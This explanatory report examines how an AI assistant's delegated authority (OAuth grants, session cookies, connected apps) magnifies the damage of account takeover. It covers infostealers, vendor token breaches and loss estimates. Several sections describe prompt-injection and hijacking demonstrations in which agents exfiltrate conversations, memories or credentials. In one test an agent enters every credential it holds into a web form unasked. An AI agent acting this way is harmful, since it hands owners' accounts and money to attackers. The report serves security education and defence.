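# How delegated agent authority changes the consequences of individual account takeover

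## Account takeover and delegated authority

Account takeover happens when someone other than the owner gains working control of an account. Thieves have done this to email, bank and shopping accounts for decades, and the first loss was usually whatever the account itself held. The loss is wider when the account controls an AI assistant. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, and an assistant is an agent that serves one person, the owner, who connects it to other accounts so it can act there. Its delegated authority is the set of actions the owner has allowed it to take in their name. A thief who takes over the owner's assistant account also gains that authority.

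In an invented case, Ruth's assistant can read and send her email, pay by card and message her contacts. A thief gets into her account with the company that runs the assistant, and can now use it to do all of this without having her email password or card number. The thief asks the assistant to find the builder's last invoice and report what Ruth still owes. Next, the thief has it write to her brother from her address, in her usual style, asking him to send $800 today. Then the thief has it order two phones to a new address.

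Access to the mailbox can also give a thief access to other accounts, because many services let people reset a forgotten password with an emailed link or code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product that ChatGPT Work has since replaced, describes an attack in which a malicious comment on a web page directs the agent to fetch a reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile site. A thief logged in as Ruth can ask the agent for the code directly.

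Suppose the same thief had found only a chat history. The thief could read everything Ruth ever typed. People tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, so some of it could be used for blackmail. But the thief couldn't use the account to act on her behalf. To get money, the thief would need a second attack, on her bank or her brother, which may fail. A connected assistant lets the thief skip much of that work.

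Most assistants ask for confirmation before they make a payment or send a message, but a thief who has taken over the account can answer the prompt. For example, ChatGPT can operate a browser on a remote computer, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that it asks for confirmation in the chat before a booking or a payment. These prompts help when the agent has misread its instructions, but they do little against account takeover unless answering them requires fresh proof of identity.

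This section covers the harm that follows when an attacker gains the authority of an account owner or of the owner's agent. That includes prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the agent will read it, written to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. While this works, the attacker directs the agent's authority without having stolen any credential. An agent can also cost its owner money through its own mistakes, such as booking the wrong week or writing to the wrong person, but these have their own remedies and are a separate subject from account takeover.

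### How a service decides that a request is allowed

A credential is anything that proves to a service that a request is allowed. Examples include passwords, passkeys (cryptographic keys stored on the owner's device), session cookies and tokens. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using credentials for authentication, which confirms who someone is, and for authorization, which determines what that identity may do.

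Ruth authenticates herself when she logs in by typing her password and perhaps a code from her phone. Doing this for every page would be tedious, so the service opens a session, a period during which it treats requests from her browser as hers. It stores a session cookie, a short string of data, in the browser, and the browser sends the cookie back with each later request. The service checks the cookie instead of asking for the password again.

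This convenience carries a risk, because the cookie generally works for whoever holds it. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, noted in August 2026 that the cookie saved in ChatGPT's cloud browser is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. The second factor protects the login, which the cookie lets its holder skip. Some services detect when a cookie turns up on a strange device, or ask for the password again before a sensitive step, but an account owner can't assume that a service does either.

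Software that works on someone's behalf usually carries a token instead of a session cookie. A token can grant only some of the owner's powers, whereas a session cookie generally grants all of them.

### The OAuth grant, step by step

Large services mostly issue such tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, illustrates it with a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site, without giving the printer her username and password. With an assistant in place of the printer and Ruth's mailbox in place of the photos, it goes like this:

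1. Ruth chooses "connect" in the assistant. The assistant sends her browser to the mail provider, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She logs in on the provider's own page, so the assistant never receives her password. The provider shows her the permissions and she approves them.
3. The provider sends her browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
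4. The assistant calls the mail service and presents the access token. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then hands over the mail.
5. When the access token expires, the assistant presents the refresh token to the provider's authorization server, the machine that issues tokens, and gets a new access token. Ruth takes no part in this and may be asleep.

An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, for calling a service. A refresh token obtains new access tokens without a new login. A token's scope specifies which kinds of action it permits. For example, Google's guide for developers explains that a token for the Calendar service does not give access to Contacts. Hardt uses "authorization grant" only for the code and its equivalents in step 3. In everyday use, the OAuth grant is the whole standing permission that Ruth created in step 2, which is the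 sense that matters when something goes wrong.

The grant can outlive a password change because of the refresh token, which represents the approval Ruth gave. In step 5 the authorization server checks the token and, where it can, the identity of the program presenting it, but it doesn't check her password. Changing the password therefore keeps out a thief who knew the old one but leaves the grant in place, unless the service has chosen to revoke grants when a password changes.

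Google has tied them together in part. Winser and Chun (2016), in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, announced that when users in a company's Google domain changed their passwords, Google would revoke the tokens of apps that reached their mailboxes through Gmail scopes. Revocation means making a credential stop working before it expires. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes the present rule, which covers access tokens and refresh tokens alike but has gaps:

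- Programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool, keep their access even if they read mail.
- If the owner changes the password from an Android device, that device keeps its sync token.
- A mail session already open over the older IMAP protocol runs on until its access token lapses, usually within an hour.

Calendar access can also survive a password change. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support note from a company whose software connects to people's Google accounts, explains that a refresh token stays valid if calendar is its only scope. If Ruth's assistant holds separate grants for mail and calendar, changing her Google password cuts off access to her mail but not to her calendar, which shows when her house is empty.

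An owner also cannot count on the refresh token expiring soon. Google limits it to seven days when the app is still in testing and requests more than basic profile details, but the 2012 OAuth standard has no field for a refresh token's lifetime. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes adding one, along with a second field for when the owner's approval ends.

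### Borrowing the owner's login, or holding a token

The older way to let a program into an account was to give it the password. Hardt lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form, and services have to keep accepting passwords despite their weaknesses. The program gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The owner cannot shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all of them. A break-in at any one of those programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

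Agents that work in a browser revive much of this arrangement, even when nobody hands over a password. With OpenAI's cloud browser, the owner types the password into a secure form, the model never sees it, and ChatGPT does not store it. However, the signed-in session persists for later tasks until it expires. Every request the agent then makes carries the owner's session, and the website cannot tell from that credential whether the agent or the owner sent the request.

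Some websites detect automated browsing and block it, as OpenAI acknowledges. But a site that can only detect an agent must either turn it away or let it do everything the owner can do. South and colleagues describe a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and gives it access to all the patient records.

They propose authenticated delegation, which lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The service could then give the agent a lower limit than the owner, or cut off the agent and leave the owner logged in. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, similarly define a delegated identity by what a person or organisation has authorised it to do, and add that each further handover must narrow the permissions.

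Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (fixed passwords for software). Those figures describe companies. Households have no IT department to set up something better, so an agent's owner mostly gets whatever arrangement the product came with.

It is better to give the agent its own token, because a service can limit and revoke that token separately. The strictest designs permit only named actions, recipients and amounts. But what a token allows depends on the scopes the product requested. Google advises developers to request each scope when they need it. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users to choose "Select all" if their Google connection fails because permissions are missing. Users can connect fewer Google apps, but they must approve every permission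 requested for each app they connect.

Changing the settings inside the assistant does not reduce the token's access either. ChatGPT's settings, which range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", control when ChatGPT asks for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that changing them does not revoke access the provider has already granted. Someone who steals a working access token and calls the mail service directly bypasses ChatGPT's approval prompts.

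Refresh tokens are somewhat harder for an attacker to use. If the assistant runs on its maker's servers, the authorization server can also require the assistant's own secret before accepting the token. Hardt assumes that an attacker can extract any such secret from an app on the owner's device, so the check gives much less protection there.

Some connections fall in between. ChatGPT reaches iCloud Mail with an app-specific password, a separate password the owner creates for one program. The owner doesn't have to share the main password but still has to give ChatGPT a password.

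### What assistants may do at the end of 2026

Assistants can read more freely than they can do anything else. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* lists searching Gmail and reading Drive files among the ordinary tasks of Gemini Spark, Google's agent. Claude does the same and opens attachments, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Since late 2026, paying Claude users in the United States have also been able to link bank, card, loan and investment accounts so that Claude can show balances and spending. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives. The owner doesn't have to be present, and a thief could presumably set up such a task and wait for a particular message.

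Agents usually need the account owner's approval to send a message, but the owner can often turn this requirement off. By default, Claude needs approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, it can send without approval unless an automated check flags the message, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Google's Spark can draft, reply to and forward emails, and Google designed it to get approval before sending anything. In ChatGPT, the owner can choose "Allow all actions" for some apps but can't make it the default for the whole account.

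Companies are more careful about payment, but their limits differ. ChatGPT can place trades through certain plugins, but the owner must confirm each one with the financial provider, and no saved setting replaces that step. This could stop a thief if the provider asks for something the thief lacks. Claude can book and buy through consumer services, and Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* says it is designed to check first. However, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from making any purchase in the owner's browser, whatever mode the owner has chosen. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse, which launched in September 2026, pays with a one-time card.

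Access to the owner's logins probably deserves more attention than any of these, because it reaches services the owner never deliberately connected. Spark can work in the owner's Chrome browser, where it can reach every site the owner is signed in to and, with permission, use saved passwords. Claude's desktop app has a built-in browser that can import login cookies from the owner's usual browser. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that every site on the import list is selected by default, with banking and email sites labelled and placed at the top so the owner can deselect them. The same page strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts.

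Claude asks permission before it first acts on a site, and it blocks sites that Anthropic rates as high-risk. But an owner who clicks straight through the import has still copied a working bank session into Claude's browser. While the desktop app is open and online, anyone logged in to the owner's Claude account can direct that browser from a phone.

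## Finding the ways into an agent's authority

The first task in limiting the harm is to list every point from which someone else could command the agent or use its credentials. Ruth's list includes the password to the assistant, which is the only item most people would name, as well as the chat thread where she sends the assistant errands, the laptop that holds its login, the servers where its maker keeps the token for her mailbox, and every web page and email the assistant reads.

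An attacker can get in through an account used to give the agent orders, credentials copied from the owner's device, credentials stolen from a company that stores them, or prompt injection. The usual advice after a break-in is to change the password and turn on a second factor. It helps to know which route the attacker used, because that advice works well against some of these attacks and does nothing about others.

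### Accounts that give the agent orders

The simplest way to gain an agent's authority is to log in to the owner's account with the company that runs the assistant, as Ruth's thief did. The thief also gets the chat history and whatever the assistant remembers about the owner. The owner might notice an alert about a new login, a conversation she never started, or an odd message in her sent mail, but a careful thief would delete what they could.

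The usual advice is good here. A second factor stops a thief who has only the password, and a new password keeps that thief out afterwards. Neither removes a thief who already holds a session cookie unless the service ends the account's open sessions, so the owner should also log out every other device.

Many agents also take instructions through other services, such as messaging apps. SecurityWeek reported that people can message Muse, Meta's assistant, in its own app or in WhatsApp. OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in November 2025, runs on the owner's computer and can take instructions over Telegram. Anyone who sets up an agent this way makes their messaging account a login for the agent, with no reminder of this in the messaging app.

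In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested what an attacker could do after taking over such an account. They work for Okta, which sells login and access software to companies. They assumed that the owner had given OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, full access to a computer, including Keychain, Apple's store for saved passwords. They also assumed that the owner regularly controlled the agent over Telegram and that the attacker had already taken over the Telegram account. The attacker obtained an OAuth token from the owner's computer through the Telegram chat alone.

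So the owner could recover the Telegram account while the attacker still had a credential that works without it. The attacker could also have changed or deleted the agent's long-term memory and daily notes. The owner therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's own record of what happened, and should check the logs of the mail service, the bank and anything else the agent could reach.

The test used nearly the broadest permissions an owner can grant and began with the Telegram account already taken over, so it can't show how often this happens. Agents built on Claude models often detected malicious requests, and one refused to provide code that would have exposed credentials it held. But the results varied from one exchange to the next, so an owner can't rely on a model's caution to stop an attacker.

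In one test from the same work, the owner had earlier clicked "always allow" for certain Keychain items, and the agent fetched a Wi-Fi password and sent it to an attacker over Telegram. In another, OpenClaw prompted the user in the chat for their login to the social network X. Chats with Telegram bots are not end-to-end encrypted, so Telegram could read the reply, and so could anyone who later got into the user's Telegram account.

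When a thief gets into the messaging account, the owner has to secure that account itself, by giving it its own second factor and checking which devices are logged in. Changing the password to the assistant, or to the email account behind it, does not remove the thief's access.

### Credentials on the owner's device

An infostealer is malware that copies saved credentials and session data from a device. Criminals have used infostealers for years to collect browser passwords and cookies, and they can collect more if the device also has an agent on it.

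In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks these infections, reported that an infostealer had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. The haul included:

- a gateway token, which OpenClaw's control program accepts as proof that a command comes from the owner;
- the private key that identifies the owner's device;
- the agent's memory files and the file of instructions that shapes its behaviour.

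An attacker with the gateway token could connect to the victim's agent remotely if the victim had left its port open to the internet. The private key could let the attacker sign messages as the victim's device and perhaps get past checks that admit only known devices. Hudson Rock inferred from the agent's instructions that the memory files likely held daily logs, private messages and calendar events. Those would help a thief write to Ruth's brother in her voice, even without the token.

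Hudson Rock reported one infected machine and no use of the stolen files, which is weak evidence of harm but better evidence that the theft is easy. The malware had no feature written for OpenClaw. It collected files by type and folder name, and the agent's folder happened to match. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write dedicated modules, as they already have for Chrome and Telegram. Thieves also benefit because OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file when a service doesn't offer OAuth. Kirk and Daly consider Keychain or a password manager much safer.

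An agent's add-ons can carry malware. Paubox, an email security company, reports that the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious add-ons, called "skills", in OpenClaw's official repository in early February 2026. They delivered infostealers aimed at cryptocurrency traders, and one attacker's skills had nearly 7,000 downloads before McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team.

Malware can also take over an agent that is running. According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026), Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle released a working demonstration against Muse on September 21, 2026. Malware on the owner's Mac could read what the owner dictated to Muse, add instructions that Muse would follow, and capture a token that signs in to the owner's Muse account. With that token, Wardle could read the chat history and control the assistant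 directly.

The token also worked across devices. Wardle used it to make Muse on his own iPhone, which had no malware, report the phone's exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them on its own.

Meta removed the weakness from the Mac app within a day. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta stressed that this was not a remote exploit, since the attacker must already be running code on the Mac. That is correct, and Wardle agreed that the flaw could not break into a Mac by itself. But he pointed out that a remote attacker could get code running through the common trick of persuading people to paste a command into their own computer. Wardle tested his own devices, and there is no report of anyone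 using the flaw against the public.

The general problem will remain after this bug is fixed. macOS normally stops one app from reading another's files or using its microphone access, which limits ordinary malware. But the owner has granted the assistant many such permissions, so malware that controls it gets them all. The owner probably wouldn't notice, and Wardle warned that security software might not either, because the commands come from a legitimate, signed app.

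A second factor is as little help against a stolen token as against a stolen cookie. Changing a password can make things worse if the owner types the new one on the infected machine, so the owner should first clean that machine or use a different one. Even then, changing a web password doesn't affect OpenClaw's gateway token or device key, which the owner has to replace in OpenClaw itself.

### Credentials at the companies that store them

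An agent that runs on its maker's servers stores its tokens there, so an attacker can steal them without compromising any of the owner's devices. One break-in at the maker can therefore expose many owners.

The largest incident here involved Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sold to businesses. The businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated for Google, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

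The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues judged that the main purpose was to collect credentials. Companies had apparently been leaving passwords in customer records and support tickets, so the attacker could find them with a token that could only read those records. Someone with Ruth's mail token could search her mailbox for credentials too.

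Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on August 20. When Google published its findings on August 26, Salesloft was saying that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. An owner who gets a notice like this should make the same assumption from the start, because the first report of a breach often understates its scope.

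The limits of the grants held, so the attacker could reach only the mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, not the other accounts at the same company.

The Context.ai incident began with a consumer product and is closer to Ruth's situation. In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite with AI agents that built presentations and documents and could act in users' other applications if users let them. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), published on April 19, says that an intruder got into the company's Amazon cloud environment in March and likely took OAuth tokens belonging to some of these users. The intruder appears to have used one of the tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace (Google's office suite for companies). Vercel hosts websites and apps for other businesses.

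Vercel wasn't even a customer of Context.ai. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for the consumer product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let that go through. Vercel (2026) describes the rest:

1. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That led to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform.
3. From there the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems.
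4. The attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep passwords and keys.

Vercel warned those customers that they had to replace the exposed secrets even if they deleted their projects or Vercel accounts, because the secrets might still give access to the customers' own systems. Vercel did not close the incident until October.

Trend Micro, a security company, traces the break-in at Context.ai to an infostealer infection there in about February 2026, although Context.ai's statement doesn't mention one. Vercel estimated that the compromise of Context.ai's Google app potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations. If Trend Micro is right, the kind of malware that robbed one OpenClaw user can, depending on whose computer it infects, lead to the tokens of hundreds of people.

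Context.ai believed in March that it had stopped the intrusion, and it told the one customer it had identified as affected. It learned about the consumer tokens in April, partly from information Vercel provided. It had already shut the product down by then, but a shutdown doesn't invalidate tokens that someone has already copied. The people whose tokens the intruder had probably taken went several weeks without a warning.

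The main difficulty with the theft of an OAuth token is that the account owner is unlikely to notice it. She sees an app she approved herself, still on the list of connected apps, and any activity appears under that app's name. The evidence is in the service's logs, which a company may check but a private person rarely will. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) notes that a second factor does not stop someone with a stolen OAuth token.

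Changing the password might help if the service revokes that kind of token when the password changes, but nothing has happened to prompt the owner to change it. The reliable step is to revoke the app's access at the service that granted it.

### Text that the agent reads

Prompt injection is the only route that requires no account or credential. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document and waits for the agent to read them. If the agent follows them, its requests carry valid credentials and come from the usual place, so the service is unlikely to refuse them.

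Approval prompts protect more here than in an account takeover, because the real owner answers them rather than the attacker. If Ruth's assistant asks to email a stranger while it is comparing dishwashers, she may well wonder why. But a prompt helps only if the harmful action triggers one.

*A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises a demonstration against Meta's Muse assistant that the security firm NebuSec published on November 20, 2026. When Muse opened a malicious page, the page could send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server, and could alter them, without any approval prompt. Altered memories could influence tasks the assistant does weeks later.

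The researchers then combined this with ordinary software flaws, one in Muse's built-in browser and one in Linux, and took full control of the cloud computer that Meta assigns to each user. That gave them the stored credentials for the user's connected accounts.

Meta had designed Muse for this threat. Columbus explains that the agent never holds the real tokens. A separate program called Sentinel inserts them when a request leaves the machine, and it also approves the agent's network access. NebuSec said each control worked as designed, but the attack still succeeded and even reached Sentinel. The attack did not get into any other user's machine.

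This was a laboratory demonstration, and NebuSec says Muse's team has fixed all the flaws, though Meta has not publicly confirmed this. The demonstration still weakens the assumption that a hijacked agent can misuse credentials but can't give them away. An attacker who obtains the credentials no longer needs the agent.

Some agents will give credentials away without any attack. Kirk and Daly set up a website for an imaginary pie business, with a form that asked for an email address and other routine details. An agent entered every credential it had in the email field, including passwords and API keys, though nobody had asked for them. The agent ran on a small model without the usual safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about commercial assistants. Even so, the only sure way to prevent an agent from entering a secret in a web form is to give it no access to that secret.

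Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. Kirk and Daly cite OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, which says it is unclear whether a foolproof way to prevent it exists. The companies that build the models don't claim to have one either. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, collects protective measures at several layers and ends with a list of unsolved technical problems.

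Changing the password or adding a second factor does not stop prompt injection, because the attacker never logs in. The owner's best chance of noticing it is in the agent's activity log, if there is one. Muse, for example, records what the agent did and what it plans to do. If the injection may have exposed stored credentials, the owner should treat them as stolen and replace them.

### Whether thieves have made money this way

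None of these reports describes a thief turning a personal assistant's stolen credentials into money, so they don't show how often it happens. Hudson Rock saw only the theft of files from a machine. Wardle, NebuSec and Okta were testing. The attackers in the Drift and Vercel incidents used tokens from AI products against companies, to read data and look for more credentials.

The malicious OpenClaw skills come closest to ordinary theft, since they were aimed at people who trade cryptocurrency. But the thieves used the agent to deliver malware, and nothing in the report suggests they were interested in what the agent itself was allowed to do.

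Such theft may still be rare, or victims and banks may record it as ordinary card fraud or a hacked email account because nobody asks whether an assistant was involved. The incidents aren't enough to settle this, but they do show that attackers have stolen agents' tokens and that the tokens work when someone else uses them.

### A checklist of entry points

The owner should go through this list once for each agent and write down what an attacker could reach through each item. Anyone reviewing someone else's setup can ask the same questions, and should count an item as open if nobody knows the answer.

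- **The assistant account.** Which devices and browsers are logged in to it? Which email address or phone number can reset its password?
- **Channels that give orders.** Can the agent take instructions from WhatsApp, Telegram or another service? Who else can post in that chat?
- **Old conversations.** Has the owner ever typed a password or pasted a key into a chat with the agent?
- **Devices.** Which computers and phones hold the agent's app, its settings folder or a browser profile it uses? An old laptop in a drawer counts.
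- **Add-ons.** Who wrote each skill or plugin, and does the owner still use it?
- **The agent's own software.** Is it up to date? University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious website steal the user's token and take full control of OpenClaw's gateway. Version 2026.1.29 fixed it.
- **Exposure to the internet.** If the agent runs at home, can outsiders reach its control port? Paubox describes OpenClaw set-ups that treated all internet traffic as trusted because of a configuration mistake.
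- **Connected apps.** Which companies appear on the list of connected apps at Google, Microsoft and every other service the agent uses? The owner should include products that have since closed, as Context.ai's did.
- **Keys outside that list.** Has the owner given the agent an API key or an app-specific password? Columbus points out that an API key creates no OAuth grant, so a check of OAuth grants will miss it. The owner has to look for it at the service that issued it.
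- **Saved logins.** Can the agent use passwords from a browser or a password manager? Meta plans to let Muse use a person's existing logins through the password manager 1Password, which would put many more accounts within its reach.
- **Material from strangers.** Which inboxes, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations does the agent read, and what can it do without asking while it reads them?

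## Estimating what one takeover can cost

Once Ruth knows how a thief could get in, she can estimate her exposure, which is the loss that one stolen credential can cause before someone stops it. No good figures exist yet for losses through hijacked assistants, so she starts from losses in ordinary account takeovers and adjusts for what the agent can do.

### What account takeovers cost now

The FBI received about 4,700 complaints from victims of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The mean loss was about $76,500 per complaint.

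Ruth shouldn't take this as a typical loss, because people are more likely to complain to the FBI when they have lost a lot, and some victims are businesses. The FBI's public warning *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) covers thefts from payroll accounts as well as personal bank accounts. With so few complaints, one company that loses $5 million adds about $1,000 to the mean.

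The count is also unstable. When the FBI issued that warning in November 2025, it had received more than 5,100 complaints since January, with losses of $262 million. It later reported fewer complaints but higher losses for the whole year. It may have reclassified some complaints, since it cautions that a complaint's crime type and loss can change.

Most victims never contact the FBI. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026), which draws on consumer surveys, estimates that account takeover affected 6 million people in 2025 and caused more than $15 billion in losses, or roughly $2,500 per victim. If that is right, fewer than one victim in a thousand reported to the FBI, but their reports covered over 2% of the losses, as you would expect if mainly the worst-hit people complain. The comparison is rough because the FBI and Javelin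 may define account takeover differently.

Two other sources don't depend on victims going to the authorities. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) uses a US government survey. Only 7% of the victims in it had told the police, and only 3% of those whose email or social media account had been misused. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (UK Finance, 2026) uses British banks' records.

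| Source | What it covers | Cases | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints of account takeover, 2025 | About 4,700 | About $76,500 |
| Javelin Strategy & Research | Consumers hit by account takeover, 2025 | 6 million | About $2,500 |
| UK Finance | Unauthorised transfers through online, phone or mobile banking, 2025 | 37,646 | About £2,770 |
| UK Finance | Takeovers of card accounts, 2025 | 82,030 | About £460 |
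| Harrell and Thompson | Misuse of a bank account, 2021 | 5.7 million | $680 among the 83% who lost money |
| Harrell and Thompson | Misuse of an email or social media account, 2021 | 3.9 million | $2,730 among the 9% who lost money |

Even the lower means are higher than the typical loss. Across all the identity theft that Harrell and Thompson measured, the median loss was $200 among people who lost anything. The email figures are the most relevant to an assistant that reads and sends mail. In that group, 91% of victims lost no money, and the rest lost an average of $2,730. Ruth can't tell from an average whether she would lose money, because that depends largely on what the thief can reach.

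### What an agent adds

An agent could make a takeover worse in five ways. It puts several accounts behind one credential, works quickly, stores information about the owner, writes in the owner's voice, and produces activity that looks normal. For each, Ruth should ask whether a thief with only her mailbox could already do the same, because a mailbox alone gives a thief access to a lot.

In *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, Li, Chen and colleagues examined 239 busy websites in about 2018. On 89.1% of them, access to the registered email was enough to reset the password, and on 81.1% it was enough to take over the account. Some of the others also required the username or blocked logins that looked unusual.

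Stronger logins don't necessarily protect an account, because account recovery can bypass them. *The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, cites an experiment in which researchers could use email alone to recover 52.1% of 71 accounts at sites with two-factor login. *Lost and Found*, a 2025 presentation at the Black Hat security conference, says that passkeys have improved login but account recovery still relies on text messages and email.

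Banks are probably the main exception. Li and colleagues couldn't open accounts at most online banks to test them, but they note that financial services commonly ask for private information or a recovery token.

The claim that agents are dangerous because they join accounts together fits companies better than households. Okta argues that separate services contain a breach. For example, someone with a stolen sales login can't reach the payroll system, but someone who controls an agent connected to both can. In a household, however, the mailbox already joins most of the accounts.

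An agent adds most to the harm from a takeover when it can reach something that email access alone won't open, such as a bank account, a saved card or a messaging app. It also lets the thief avoid resetting passwords, which would send notices to the inbox and lock the owner out. If Ruth's assistant could reach only her mail and calendar, losing control of it would do her about as much harm as losing the mailbox. That is true even if the assistant could only read her mail, since password reset codes arrive there.

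An agent's speed probably adds less to the damage than people expect. Thieves already empty bank accounts quickly, and the FBI describes takeovers with 50 or more transfers going to different accounts at the same time. An agent mainly speeds up reading and writing. It could search ten years of mail for a passport scan, or write 200 different messages in an afternoon. But a thief with access to the mailbox could copy the mail and do the same with another AI model.

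The assistant may have stored things that Ruth never put in an email, such as which of her relatives has money to lend. A thief could use this to decide whom to ask for money. Years of email would reveal much of the same information, so how much more the thief learns from the assistant depends on how much she confides in it.

Thieves also impersonated people to their contacts well before agents existed. *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?* (2021) describes attackers who break into accounts by hand to make money from the victim's contacts or personal data. They can write from the victim's real address and copy the style of the victim's sent mail.

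The agent gives the thief more channels for impersonating the victim. Suppose Ruth's brother gets a strange email from her account and texts her to check. If her agent can also read and send her texts, the thief can use it to reply that the email is genuine, and her brother would have to phone her to find out that it isn't.

Activity that looks normal may matter most after the extra accounts, because it gives the thief more time. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2026 Trends in Identity Report* (2026) covers people who asked this American organisation for help. Of the account takeovers reported to it, victims discovered 28% by checking their own accounts, 22% because the account provider told them, and 20% because they could no longer log in. About two thirds of those lockouts involved email or social media.

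A thief who controls Ruth's agent doesn't need to change her password, so she may never be locked out. The bank and the mail service would receive requests from the same program as usual, so their fraud checks would have less evidence to use. Someone who broke into the mailbox directly would usually have to log in from a new device, which some services would detect. Ruth could still spot a strange payment if she checked her statement.

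Nobody knows how many extra days this gives a thief. The FBI tagged 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. But the tag covers any complaint that mentions AI and doesn't separate cases in which a thief used the victim's own agent.

### A formula for the money

For each power that can move money, Ruth can estimate the loss she would never get back:

**Unrecovered loss = the smaller of (funds available) and (cap per day × days unnoticed), × (1 − share recovered)**

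She then adds up the results for all the powers that one credential gives.

The funds available are everything the agent could spend, not what it usually spends. For a credit card, that is all the unused credit. For a bank account, it includes the overdraft and the money in any savings account that tops it up automatically. If the agent can use both a debit card and transfers from the same account, Ruth should count that money only once.

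A daily cap belongs in the formula only if the thief can't raise it. If Ruth can change the cap in the assistant's settings without proving her identity again, so can anyone who has taken over her account, and she should treat that power as uncapped.

For the days unnoticed, she should use the longest she normally goes without checking the account, which might be a week's holiday. Without a cap, this number doesn't affect the amount stolen, because the thief can take everything in the first hour, but delay still makes the money harder to recover. The FBI warns that thieves quickly wire it to other accounts, many linked to cryptocurrency wallets, and tells victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately.

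The share of losses recovered is the hardest number to choose, and it differs between cards and transfers. UK Finance reports that banks refund almost all cases of card fraud. Harrell and Thompson's averages imply that victims of credit card misuse had recovered about 91% of their losses by the time of the survey, and victims of bank account misuse about 75%. The bank figure probably includes purchases with debit cards, which may be easier to reverse than transfers.

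For transfers, the best evidence may come from the FBI's recovery team, which asks banks to freeze stolen money. In the 3,900 incidents it handled in 2025, it froze 58% of what thieves had tried to take. For victims aged 60 and over, it froze about half. These cases averaged almost $300,000, so they aren't much like Ruth's, and freezing money doesn't guarantee that the victim gets it back. Assuming that she recovers 50% of a transfer seems reasonable but is still a guess.

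### One household without caps

Suppose Ruth's assistant can charge a credit card with $5,000 of unused credit and send transfers from a bank account that holds $8,000. The assistant has no spending cap on either, and Ruth doesn't notice the takeover for two days. She recovers 90% of the card losses and 50% of the transfers.

| Power | Thief takes | Share recovered | Ruth never gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
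| Credit card | $5,000 | 90% | $500 |
| Bank transfers | $8,000 | 50% | $4,000 |
| Total | $13,000 | | $4,500 |

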